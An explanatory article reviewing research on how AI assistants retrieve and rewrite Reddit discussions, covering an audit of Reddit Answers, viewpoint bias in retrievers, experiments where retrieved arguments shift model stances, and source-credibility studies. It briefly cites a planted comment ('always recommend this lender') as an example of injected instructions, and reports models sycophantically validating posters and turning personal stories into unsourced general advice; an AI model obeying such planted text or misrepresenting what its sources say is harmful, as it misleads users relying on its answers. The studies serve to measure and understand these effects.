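The lack of choice probably matters more to many people. Someone who describes a gambling debt under a made-up name expects other members to read it, but may not expect an assistant to reuse the story in advice to strangers.

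Moderators are also unpaid, although Reddit relies on them to keep its text worth selling. Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor estimated in 2022 that Reddit's moderators together do at least 466 hours of work a day, worth $3.4 million a year at commercial moderators' wages.

Moderators have some power when they act together, but Reddit has reduced it. In June 2023, thousands of subreddits closed temporarily to protest Reddit's new charges for programs that access the site through its API. Reddit kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed. Since 2024, moderators have needed Reddit's permission to make a public community private.

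When some Stack Overflow members deleted or defaced their answers to protest the company's deal with OpenAI, the company restored the text and suspended accounts. The answers are under a Creative Commons license, which lets anyone reuse them and which their authors can't revoke.

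## Which communities and comments are picked, and how they are rewritten

Reddit Answers mostly uses comments that were already near the top of their threads, and it turns personal stories into general advice. The evidence comes from an audit by Goyal and colleagues, who could compare the comments the tool used with those it did not use from the same threads. There is less evidence about general assistants such as ChatGPT, because much less information is available about which sources they use.

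### Ten thousand questions, asked three times

The questions came from posts made in 20 subreddits between August 2025 and July 2026. The subreddits cover personal finance, mental health, technical support, medical and legal advice, and decisions about work and family. Ten are large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and include r/legaladvice and r/relationship_advice. The other ten have a median of 210,000 subscribers and include r/Marriage and r/PersonalFinanceNZ.

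Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the posts when the researchers submitted them whole, so they had a language model condense each post into a short question, such as "Is it ever worth returning to a previous employer?" The model also removed the writer's age, sex and nationality unless the question depended on them. Real users often include such details, and Reddit Answers might return different posts to them.

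Goyal and colleagues used 500 questions from each subreddit, 10,000 in total, and put each one to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. For each of the 30,000 answers, they recorded which posts the tool listed and which comments it quoted. They then downloaded the full threads, which contained 14.68 million comments. The tool had left out nearly all of them.

### Questions that travel to other subreddits

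A typical answer drew on about seven subreddits. When a question came from a large subreddit, only 17.7% of the retrieved posts were from that subreddit, compared with 15.7% when it came from a small one.

Roughly two-thirds of the posts retrieved for questions from the ten small subreddits came from larger subreddits, while 61.8% of those retrieved for questions from the ten large subreddits came from smaller ones. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because few subreddits are larger than those in the large group. Even so, someone in r/personalfinanceindia who asks whether to pay for a brother's wedding might get an answer built mostly from bigger subreddits, whose members may expect siblings to keep their money separate.

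Reddit Answers also found popular posts more easily. Each question came from a post, so the researchers knew of one relevant post for each. The tool retrieved that post for 35.7% of questions from large subreddits and 42.6% from small ones. Among posts from large subreddits, those with a score about 2.7 times as high had 24% higher odds of being retrieved. Posts that resembled many others in their subreddit were harder to find, probably because the tool had many similar posts to choose from.

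Goyal and colleagues argue that better matches elsewhere don't explain why the tool leaves the original subreddit. They used software to estimate how close posts were in meaning to each of 589 sampled questions. For 79.3% of the questions, no retrieved post was closer than the original. This is weak support, because a language model had written each question from the original post, so few other posts could be closer. A more useful finding is that retrieved posts from the original subreddit were slightly closer to the question than those from other subreddits.

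### Same posts, same answer

Two attempts at the same question often retrieved different posts. The two sets were identical 41.8% of the time for questions from large subreddits and 24.6% of the time for questions from small ones. When the sets differed, they usually differed a lot. For large subreddits, the median pair shared about a quarter of its combined posts.

Almost all the differences in wording between attempts began with retrieval, and the model that writes the answer added little variation of its own. For large subreddits, 89.6% of the pairs of attempts that retrieved identical posts had nearly identical answers. Among pairs that retrieved different posts, that happened once in 8,657.

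Someone who asks about a loan to a brother in the morning and again in the evening may therefore get answers drawn from two different groups of people. The advice may differ less than the sources do. The median similarity between two answers to the same question was 0.91, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same subreddit. But the audit did not compare recommendations, and two answers can be similar in subject and wording even if only one recommends forgiving the debt.

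Goyal and colleagues conclude that a better writing model can't recover a perspective that the tool never retrieved. A model might add the missing view from its training, but then it would no longer be reporting what people in the threads wrote.

### Which comments the tool uses

Reddit Answers uses only a few comments from each thread. The researchers ranked every comment by score within its own thread. The median comment the tool used scored higher than about 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with about 45% for the median unused comment. Of the comments used, 92% replied directly to the post rather than to another comment, compared with 53% of all comments. They also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others.

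The researchers express the strength of each association as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. If a feature has an odds ratio of 2, comments with that feature have twice those odds, 2 to 9, which is a chance of 18%. The table applies the audit's odds ratios to an invented comment that starts with a 10% chance of selection. For features that vary by degree, such as length, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average.

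| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | Chance of selection, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score percentile | 2.88 | 24% |
| Contains a link to another site | 2.25 | 20% |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 | 18% |
| Longer | 1.79 | 17% |
| More formal | 1.49 | 14% |
| More directive ("should", "must") | 1.07 | 11% |
| More personal experience | 0.79 | 8% |
| Reddit marks it as controversial | 0.74 | 8% |

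The measure of personal experience combines words such as "I" and "my", past-tense verbs, and words for feeling and perceiving. The preference for directive language is real but tiny, while the preference for formal language is large enough to change which comments people see.

The tool rarely used unpopular comments. Only 0.53% of the comments it used had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments. Comments marked as controversial, which have drawn many upvotes and many downvotes, were about one-sixth as common among the comments used as among the others. The gap is smaller after accounting for score, position and other features, with an odds ratio of 0.74.

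Leaving out downvoted comments can improve a factual answer. In a thread about the deadline to sue over a debt, members may have downvoted a comment because it got the deadline wrong. But a comment that says "Let it go, he's family" may have a low score only because most voters in that subreddit disagree. The tool uses few comments of either kind, and a reader can't tell whether the missing ones were wrong or just unpopular.

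Comments that moderators had pinned or marked as official were also almost entirely absent. Many of these are automatic reminders of the rules, so leaving them out usually does readers no harm, but it could when a moderator has pinned a warning that the top-voted advice is dangerous.

The tool's preference for formal writing comes only partly from voters, who also favored formal comments over personal ones. A comment's score, position and age account for 51% of the association with formality and 37% of the association with personal experience.

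These comparisons are all between comments in the same thread, so a thread's topic or popularity can't explain the differences. But the researchers did not measure how well each comment answered the question. Direct answers may win more votes and also sound more formal, so the tool could be selecting them for relevance. To check this, Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post. The odds ratio for score barely changed, at 2.86. The odds ratios for formality and personal experience moved to 1.33 and 0.87, so both associations weakened but remained. The odds ratio for links fell to 1.59.

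They also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to cancel the results. To cancel the result for personal experience, it would need to be about six times as strongly related to selection as the measured features of visibility are. For formality, it would need to be 2.7 times as strongly related. Relevance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. The results don't show how Reddit's software works. It might weigh scores directly or read only the first few comments in each thread, and either would produce much the same figures.

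### From personal story to general advice

The researchers then compared the quoted comments with the answers for 1,000 of the questions. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments and 0.06% in the answers. Past-tense words fell from 2.7% to 0.9%, and formality rose from 0.65 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fall in past-tense words is stronger evidence than the fall in "I" that answers hide whose experience they describe. An answer can leave out "I" and still be plainly about one person, as in "One commenter forgave her brother's debt", but an accurate report of someone's experience would normally keep the past tense. Together, the two changes suggest that the answers turn much of what people did into advice about what to do.

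The answers did not sound more certain than the comments. Cautious words such as "may" rose from 4.0% in the comments to 4.7% in the answers, while words expressing certainty fell from 1.5% to 1.3%. But readers can't tell from cautious wording whether a claim rests on one person's story or fifty. Goyal and colleagues call this loss "evidentiary flattening".

The researchers used two methods to check 2,000 claims against the comments. One method flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%; 8.7% were flagged by both. Answers about finance had the highest rate of flagged claims with either method.

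### A divided thread that comes out as agreement

Suppose a woman posts in a small family subreddit that her brother owes her $2,000 and asks whether to forgive the debt. Of the 40 people who comment, 22 think he should repay her and 18 would let it go. Someone else later asks Reddit Answers the same question.

1. By then, members have voted mostly for comments they agree with. Eight of the ten highest comments favor repayment.
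2. Reddit Answers retrieves this thread along with several from a larger subreddit about personal finance, where most commenters recommend written agreements.
3. From the woman's thread, the tool selects three comments. Two favor repayment, including "You should agree on a schedule in writing." The third reads, "I let my sister off in 2019. Money was tight for months, but we had Christmas together again." The tool takes four more comments from the finance threads, all for repayment.
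4. The tool writes: "Most people recommend a written repayment schedule. In some cases, forgiving the debt may help preserve the relationship."

In the woman's thread, 45% of the commenters would forgive the debt, but they wrote only two of the top ten comments and one of the seven that the answer draws on. The answer leaves out the sister, the months without money and the Christmas. Nothing in it is false, since "most people" is true of both the seven comments and the original forty, but the reader can't tell whether the majority was 55% or 95%.

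The audit makes such an outcome plausible but does not show how often it happens. Goyal and colleagues measured how visible comments were and how they sounded, but did not record which side each comment took. If the comments in favor of forgiving the debt had won more votes, the same steps would have exaggerated support for forgiveness. Retrieving threads from several subreddits can also widen the range of views, for instance if some come from people who regret suing a relative. To measure the effect on values, researchers would need to label each comment's position and compare how common each position is in the threads and in the answers.

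### What two general models cited instead

An assistant that searches the whole web may behave differently. When the researchers required GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to search for the same 1,000 questions, none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 citations and seven of GPT-5's 2,065 linked to Reddit. When searching was optional, 11 of the 762 citations (1.4%) did. The models far more often cited institutions such as the US tax agency, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic.

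The two models seldom showed users a forum thread when answering advice questions like these. The result may not hold for the ChatGPT app or for assistants that cite Reddit more, such as Perplexity. The timing may also have affected the result. The questions include posts from July 2026, so the tests may have been run around the time Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT collapsed that August.

GPT-5 and Reddit Answers both used "I" and "my" much less often than the Reddit comments did, though GPT-5 used them more (0.9%) than Reddit Answers. The models weren't rewriting the comments, so this comparison only shows how they normally write. GPT-5 was less formal than the commenters, so an AI answer doesn't have to sound official.

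The models may also have read forum posts that they didn't cite. Search Engine Journal reports that, in Ahrefs data, ChatGPT cited about half of all the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from its dedicated Reddit source.

### Choosing a subreddit before reading it

ChatGPT sometimes chooses which community to consult before it has seen any search results. In a case Mohanadasan documented, ChatGPT responded to a question about selling on Whatnot, a live online auction marketplace, by writing a search limited to r/whatnotapp. *ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) gives further details. Of the 71 results, 48 were Reddit threads. The search already included the subreddit's name, so the model had probably learned of the community in training.

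Four days earlier, on the same account, ChatGPT had answered a question about the best live-chat software for customer support. It retrieved 221 pages, including 84 from Reddit, but cited none of the Reddit pages. Mohanadasan guesses that most practical knowledge about selling on Whatnot is in that one subreddit, whereas software companies publish plenty of material about their own products. The guess is reasonable, but it is based on two conversations, and OpenAI has not confirmed how these searches work.

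Other observations suggest that the Whatnot search was not an isolated case. Willison believes, from his own tests, that ChatGPT's search tool accepts a query, a time limit and a choice of websites, which would fit the ten-year limit in Mohanadasan's record. Peec reports that when ChatGPT restricts a search to a single site that doesn't belong to a brand, that site is Reddit 71% of the time. It also found that Grok, xAI's assistant, ran Reddit-only searches in 10.5% of its chats.

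A model's prior knowledge may also limit what it takes from search results. In *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, Mohanadasan reports that brands in ChatGPT's first search query appeared in 68.9% of its final answers, compared with 2.1% for brands that turned up only in the results. The gap is partly because models name leading brands first, and those brands would probably have made the list anyway.

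These examples are all commercial, but the choice of subreddit could matter more for a moral question. If ChatGPT searched only r/personalfinance instead of r/relationship_advice for a question about the unpaid loan, it could favor one set of values before reading any comments.

### Viewpoints that search systems miss

Searching the whole web doesn't guarantee a wider range of views. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six retrievers, the programs that find documents for a model, on a collection with equal numbers of texts for and against various claims. The queries were neutral, so an unbiased retriever should have ranked a supporting text first half the time. The six retrievers did so 58.5% of the time on average, ranging from 55.5% to 66.1%.

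That tilt is modest, but it affects the text a model is most likely to use. It could also make an idea seem more widely accepted just because someone asked about it. A neutral search on whether siblings should charge each other interest would slightly overrepresent people who think they should.

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested whether retrievers find every side of a question. Their benchmark, BERDS, has about 3,200 questions, each with two or more viewpoints, from opinion surveys, a debate website and a collection of opposing arguments. A retriever succeeds on a question only if its top five 100-word passages together contain all the listed viewpoints.

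The best retriever succeeded on 39.5% of the questions when it searched a large snapshot of the web, and on 35.4% when it searched passages from Google's top 100 results. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers, the pool covered every viewpoint for 89% of questions with the web snapshot and 81% with Google's results. Hundreds of passages naturally cover more viewpoints than five passages do, but the result shows that the low success rates come mainly from how retrievers rank passages, much less from gaps in what people have written.

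The wording of the query also affected the results. A statement favoring one side made them lean further toward that side, and the opposite statement moved them back. An assistant that sends several differently worded queries could do better than the retrievers in these tests, which received one query at a time.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model decided whether each passage contained a viewpoint. The model agreed with human judgments 87.6% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The retrievers are also research systems from 2024 or earlier, not the private search systems behind today's assistants.

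A system can find every viewpoint and still misrepresent how common each one is. Five passages that include one dissenting view pass the BERDS test whether 2% or 50% of people hold that view. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* and warn of "artificial consensus" where people disagree. They surveyed 36 major test collections for retrieval-augmented generation and found only one that tests how well a system combines opinions. Developers who rely on the others could keep improving their scores without noticing that their systems leave out people's views.

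### What readers conclude from a summary

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of a discussion summary affects what readers infer about the commenters' opinions. They showed 144 participants simulated discussion threads with AI summaries, either as text or as the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made participants more likely to conform to the majority. Text summaries made them less likely to change their own opinions and could make a discussion look more evenly balanced than it was.

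A summary can therefore mislead in two opposite ways. If selection removes most of the minority's comments, readers will think a divided group agrees. If the summary gives each side one sentence, as in "some would forgive the debt, while others would insist on repayment", readers may think a 90-to-10 split is even. Accurate percentages would correct both errors, but the experiment suggests that they also put pressure on readers to side with the majority. That pressure may help on a question of fact, if the majority is well informed, but not on a question of values, such as whether to forgive a brother.

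AI summaries can also change opinions outside forums. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page, where Google normally puts its AI Overviews, moved attitudes more than those in the middle.

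Summaries may eventually affect what people write on forums too. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media. With an AI summary on the page, participants wrote better comments but engaged less with the conversation, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. If real forum members respond the same way, a later assistant could retrieve comments influenced by an earlier summary and treat them as independent agreement.

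## Whether retrieved posts change the stance of the answer

Retrieved text can change an assistant's position, both on what is true and on what someone should do. The size of the effect depends on the question, the model and the developer's instructions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with documents that researchers chose or wrote. Researchers know much less about how ordinary forum threads affect answers, or about the advice people get from finished products such as ChatGPT.

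### A simple model of influence

A formula can make the question more exact. It is only an illustration, and no assistant calculates its answers this way:

Answer's stance = w × stance of the retrieved text + (1 − w) × stance the model would take without it

The weight w runs from 0, where the retrieved text has no effect, to 1, where it alone determines the answer. On a scale where +1 means "your brother must repay the loan" and −1 means "forgive the debt", suppose the retrieved threads average +0.6 and the model on its own would lean slightly toward forgiveness, at −0.2. If w is 0.5, the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = +0.2, so the threads have changed mild advice to forgive the debt into mild advice to insist on repayment. If w is 0.1, the answer is −0.12, which still favors forgiveness, and the Reddit threads linked under it explain almost none of the advice.

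Nobody can estimate w when the threads and the model agree. If both are at +0.6, the answer is +0.6 whatever the weight. Researchers therefore need the answer with and without the retrieved text, and text that disagrees with the model:

w = (stance with retrieval − stance without it) ÷ (stance of the retrieved text − stance without it)

Several things should make w large: a model with no firm view from training, an instruction to rely on the sources, a question that leaves out important details, and retrieved pages that all agree. A strong prior view or distrust of the source should make it small. Real models may also depart from the formula, for instance if one dissenting comment has more influence than its share of the text would give it.

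### One-sided but accurate evidence

The clearest test on contested questions is by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They put 210 questions on 42 controversial topics to a model that answered from five retrieved documents. They added one-sided documents to the collection it searched, using supporting documents in one version and opposing documents in another. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that all 252 made verifiable claims that their sources supported.

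A second model classified each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). The table shows the average score for each version. The left column gives the added documents as a share of the debate documents on a topic.

| Added share | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

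Without any added documents, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.043, close to neutral. At the highest level, models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI shifted in the same directions as Claude, but by different amounts. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached +0.495 with supporting documents, while Google's Gemma 4 moved only to −0.095 with opposing ones.

Retrieval increased the imbalance. On an average topic, supporting documents made up 18.9% of the debate documents but 35% of those given to the model (1.74 of five). A few forum threads that closely match a question could gain influence in the same way, even if most pages on the subject take another view.

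These numbers allow a rough estimate of w. If the remaining documents were neutral on average, the stance of the five documents differed by about 0.63 between the two versions. The answers differed by 0.70, which gives a weight of 1.1. The formula does not allow a weight above 1. The estimate is probably too high because the judge had only three categories, so an answer written from two supportive documents and three neutral ones can count as fully supportive.

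The model followed its documents about as closely as it could, but Yang and colleagues had told it to answer only from them. An assistant with more freedom to use what it learned in training might follow them less. The added documents were also written by AI in an orderly style, unlike a typical Reddit comment.

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested five models that were free to disagree with the arguments they were given. He wrote 30 questions on history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side, and asked each question 50 times. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model mostly agreed with that side, before and after it was given the arguments as a block of text. The last column gives w, calculated from his results.

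| Model | Agreed without arguments | Agreed with arguments | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 57% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 47% | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |

This was a hard test because the models initially opposed the side that the arguments supported. The arguments' content mattered, since replacing them with arguments from other questions usually removed much or all of the effect. Presentation also mattered, as Gemma's agreement rose to 40% when the prompt claimed that it had already agreed with each argument. That raises its estimated weight from 0.10 to 0.40.

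On some issues, a model's stance hardly changes when it reads arguments. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on up to 107 debates from an Encyclopedia Britannica website, using neutrally worded questions and arguments written by people. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before it had read any arguments. All the models supported the view that AI benefits society. On a few issues, one-sided arguments even pushed a model slightly toward the opposite side.

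When a model had no firm view, the arguments it read could determine its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favored removal every time after reading only arguments for it and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

A single dissenting argument could also change the answers substantially. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on Obamacare, the US health-care law, when given only criticism of it. With one favorable argument added, it did so 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points. Leaving out the only comment in favor of forgiving a debt may therefore change an assistant's advice far out of proportion to that comment's share of the thread.

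*MillStone* forced the models to choose a side, whereas a normal answer can present both. Which views stay firm also depends on the model and the subject. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), opposing arguments changed many of a Mistral model's opinions, but not its views on pornography, questioning authority or religious teaching in schools. None of these experiments covered family loans or similar personal advice. Models may have weaker prior views on such personal questions than on famous political debates, which would give retrieved posts more influence, but that is a guess.

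### Misleading Reddit posts and factual answers

On factual questions, researchers can check whether retrieved posts make an answer better or worse. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, did this with real Reddit posts. Their test, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact simplified to true or false. They searched Google for Reddit posts related to each claim and collected 16,331 posts.

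Eight models judged the claims first without retrieved posts, then with them. The prompts included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. All eight models were less accurate with five retrieved posts than with none. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | No posts | Five retrieved posts | Posts labeled misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
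| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The right-hand column overstates the danger because Zeng and colleagues chose those posts for having fooled a model. They labeled a post misleading if GPT-4 judged the claim wrongly after reading it. Only 11% of the posts had this label, while 16% helped GPT-4 reach the right verdict and the rest made no difference. The middle column is better evidence about ordinary retrieval, and it shows losses of about half a percentage point to 12 points.

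Some errors came from treating an opinion as evidence, as when a post merely doubted a candidate's claim and the model called the claim false. People seemed to handle this better. In a small check with four volunteers and 64 claims, the two with little political knowledge became more accurate after reading the posts, and the two with doctoral-level training stayed about as accurate. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

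Agrawal and colleagues object that RAGuard treats Reddit discussion as misinformation to filter out. Filtering is reasonable for a claim about unemployment figures, but on a question about whether to forgive a brother, it could remove views that many people hold.

### Stereotypes in retrieved text

Retrieved text can also add assumptions about groups of people. One common test describes a man and a woman who arrived late for a board meeting and asks which was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) gave 16 models questions like this with ten retrieved sentences. More than half of the 64,142 sentences in their collection came from RedditBias, a dataset based on Reddit comments.

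The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that reversed the stereotype. On questions about gender, retrieving only stereotyped sentences raised the score from 5.2 to 14.5 points for GPT-3.5 and from 2.1 to 9.7 for o4-mini, a newer reasoning model. The score for a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen rose from −0.5 to 12.2, so retrieval could bias the answers of a model with almost no measured bias of its own. Retrieving sentences that reversed the stereotypes usually lowered the scores.

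*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) reports the opposite effect for ordinary text. When Llama 3 8B retrieved passages from Wikipedia or a general collection of web pages, its overall score on a different measure of bias fell from 2.72 to about 2.3 with either source. Asking the model to reason step by step as well raised the score to about 3.5. The two experiments are compatible because one used sentences selected for their stereotypes and the other used everyday prose. A forum thread could have either effect, depending on what its members wrote.

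Zhang and colleagues found that stereotyped sentences had much less influence when the question itself contained the facts needed to answer it. Requests for personal advice rarely contain all those facts. Someone who writes "Should I lend my brother money?" leaves out the brother's income, his past debts and his side of the story, and a model may fill the gaps with assumptions from the retrieved threads about brothers who borrow.

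### Whether models discount forum posts

Models, like careful readers, tend to give an anonymous comment less weight than official guidance, but this preference is easy to overturn. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organization, each from a different source. The facts were equally plausible, and the sources were also invented so that no real newspaper's reputation could affect the choice. Some sources were social media users with names in the style that Reddit suggests to new members, such as "GrantedMortal7505".

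Overall, the models ranked governments first and newspapers second, above named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. But every model preferred a fact from a social media user to one with no source, and models gave more weight to users with more followers.

Repeating a claim from social media reversed the models' preference for the government's version. When two users gave the same fact in separate entries, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. The shift was 30 points when one user's entry appeared twice. When the researchers listed both users above a single entry, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were apparently responding more to repeated text than to the number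 of users who gave the fact.

This weakness matters for forums because popular comments in a thread often repeat each other. If an assistant retrieves a tax office page with the correct deadline and eight comments with the same wrong one, it may give the wrong deadline. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

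Studies of real sources also found strong preferences, though they did not include forums. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of items with the same content but different source labels. The labels named news outlets, academic journals or online shops. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and these were often sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision.

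The form of a name could matter as much as the organization behind it. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the service was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. An expert who posts on Reddit under a made-up name would presumably lose even more of the credit a model would give their profession.

A preferred source can also outweigh a better match to the user's request. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that search for products, hotels or research papers. When an item from a preferred source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavored source, the models still picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never picked the worse item when the better one came from the preferred source. Hiding the sources weakened the effect,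 so the label itself influenced the choice.

It is still unclear whether models discount forum posts on questions of value. Schuster and colleagues deliberately left out questions of preference. They also warn that no ranking of sources suits every situation, and that people from marginalized groups can be more credible than institutions on some matters. A government is an authority on tax deadlines but not on what siblings owe each other. A model that discounted forum posts equally on both questions would favor institutional advice on family life for no good reason. A model that didn't discount them at all would be more influenced by whichever view the retrieved threads repeat.

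### What models learned from forums in training

Forum members have also influenced models through training, at first mostly by affecting which text was used. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages that Reddit members had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, in effect treating three net upvotes as a sign that a page was worth including. Because the text came from the linked pages rather than the comments, it reflected what Reddit members thought worth sharing more than how they argue.

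Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) later tested the effect of forum text directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They gave existing models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, then had them respond to political statements. The models generally moved toward the side of the new text, but most of the shifts were small. A modest amount of partisan writing doesn't easily override what a model has learned from a much larger body of text.

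*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the opinions expressed by nine models with those of US survey respondents. Models further trained on human feedback were closer to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans than earlier versions were. They matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over poorly. Reddit's US membership has a similar profile, but this doesn't prove that Reddit caused the pattern. The change came with the human feedback, after the models had learned from web text.

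Newer evidence also points to the later stages of training. Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models were close to politically neutral after learning from web text but leaned left after further training. They also note serious problems with such political tests, since a model may answer differently when it must choose from a list than when it can write freely.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training. One test used posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the community had blamed the poster. The model validated the poster in 4.7% of usable replies shortly before it was trained on example answers chosen by developers, and in 62.0% directly afterward. A later stage, which taught it to prefer some answers to others, lowered the rate to 52.1%. The model's support for these posters is hard to explain as something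 it copied from the forum, where members had mostly told them they were wrong.

To isolate the effect of forum text, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with forum text and one without. That would be very expensive for a large model, and leaving out Reddit would not remove the many articles that quote it.

### Developers' rules on contested questions and sources

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that should limit how far a model adopts the stance of what it reads. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, models should describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. On moral questions, they should normally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but they should call clear violations of fundamental human rights wrong.

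Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should still state well-supported facts plainly, even if some people dislike them.

Under the Model Spec, instructions inside a web page have no authority, so the model should treat a Reddit comment that says "always recommend this lender" as information about what someone wrote and not obey it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be skeptical of unreliable websites. Neither rule specifies how much weight a model should give a sincere comment about family duty.

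In experiments, retrieved arguments can override a model's reluctance to take sides. Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a position on gun control in 83.3% of *MillStone*'s trials without arguments. The refusals almost disappeared when the prompt contained arguments, even with equal numbers for each side. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to stay out of such debates. If so, the training had little effect once the model was given arguments to read.

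An extra instruction may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues added a warning that the documents might be unbalanced and asked the model to weigh the best evidence from both sides, but the model could not cite arguments it had never received. The added text reduced the lean from +0.373 to +0.256 with supporting documents, and from −0.325 to −0.291 with opposing ones.

Both experiments used prompts that requested a direct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how often users of finished products see such a lean. The rules on balance also suit political questions better than everyday ones. An assistant may list the arguments on both sides of gun control and still advise a user to put a loan to their brother in writing.

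### Models' verdicts and r/AmItheAsshole

Members of r/AmItheAsshole judge posts such as "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?", and their verdicts can be compared directly with those of models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024, each with about 32 human verdicts.

The researchers kept every verdict instead of only the most popular one. They had a model rewrite each post in neutral language and discarded any that the model could still recognize as coming from the subreddit. They then asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as people had given one.

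The best single models differed from the forum by 25 percentage points on average. If 60% of members found someone's conduct acceptable, such a model might call it acceptable 85% or 35% of the time. Models were close to the members when nearly everyone agreed, but when members were evenly divided, the gap for OpenAI's models grew to about 34 points, usually because a model called the conduct acceptable almost every time.

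The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values made up 81.6% of those they mentioned, while forum members' ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the members'. When asked about a brother's tuition fees, a model would therefore be more likely than a forum member to say that the money is yours to spend, and less likely to mention things like inclusion or communication within the family.

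According to Russo and colleagues, these models had learned from Reddit text, including this subreddit. So a model can train on a forum's arguments without reproducing its balance of opinion. Asking models to answer as members of a certain age, sex and political leaning did not close the gap. Part of the gap may come from the method, since 32 answers from one model are bound to be more alike than answers from 32 people. The filter also removed about 93% of the posts, and the rest may be unusual.

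Forum members' verdicts are not a neutral standard of morality. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites earlier research in which male and older posters received more negative judgments, though some of that difference could be due to the conflicts they described. When a model disagrees with the subreddit, its answer may correct a prejudice or introduce a new one, and readers can't tell which from the size of the gap.

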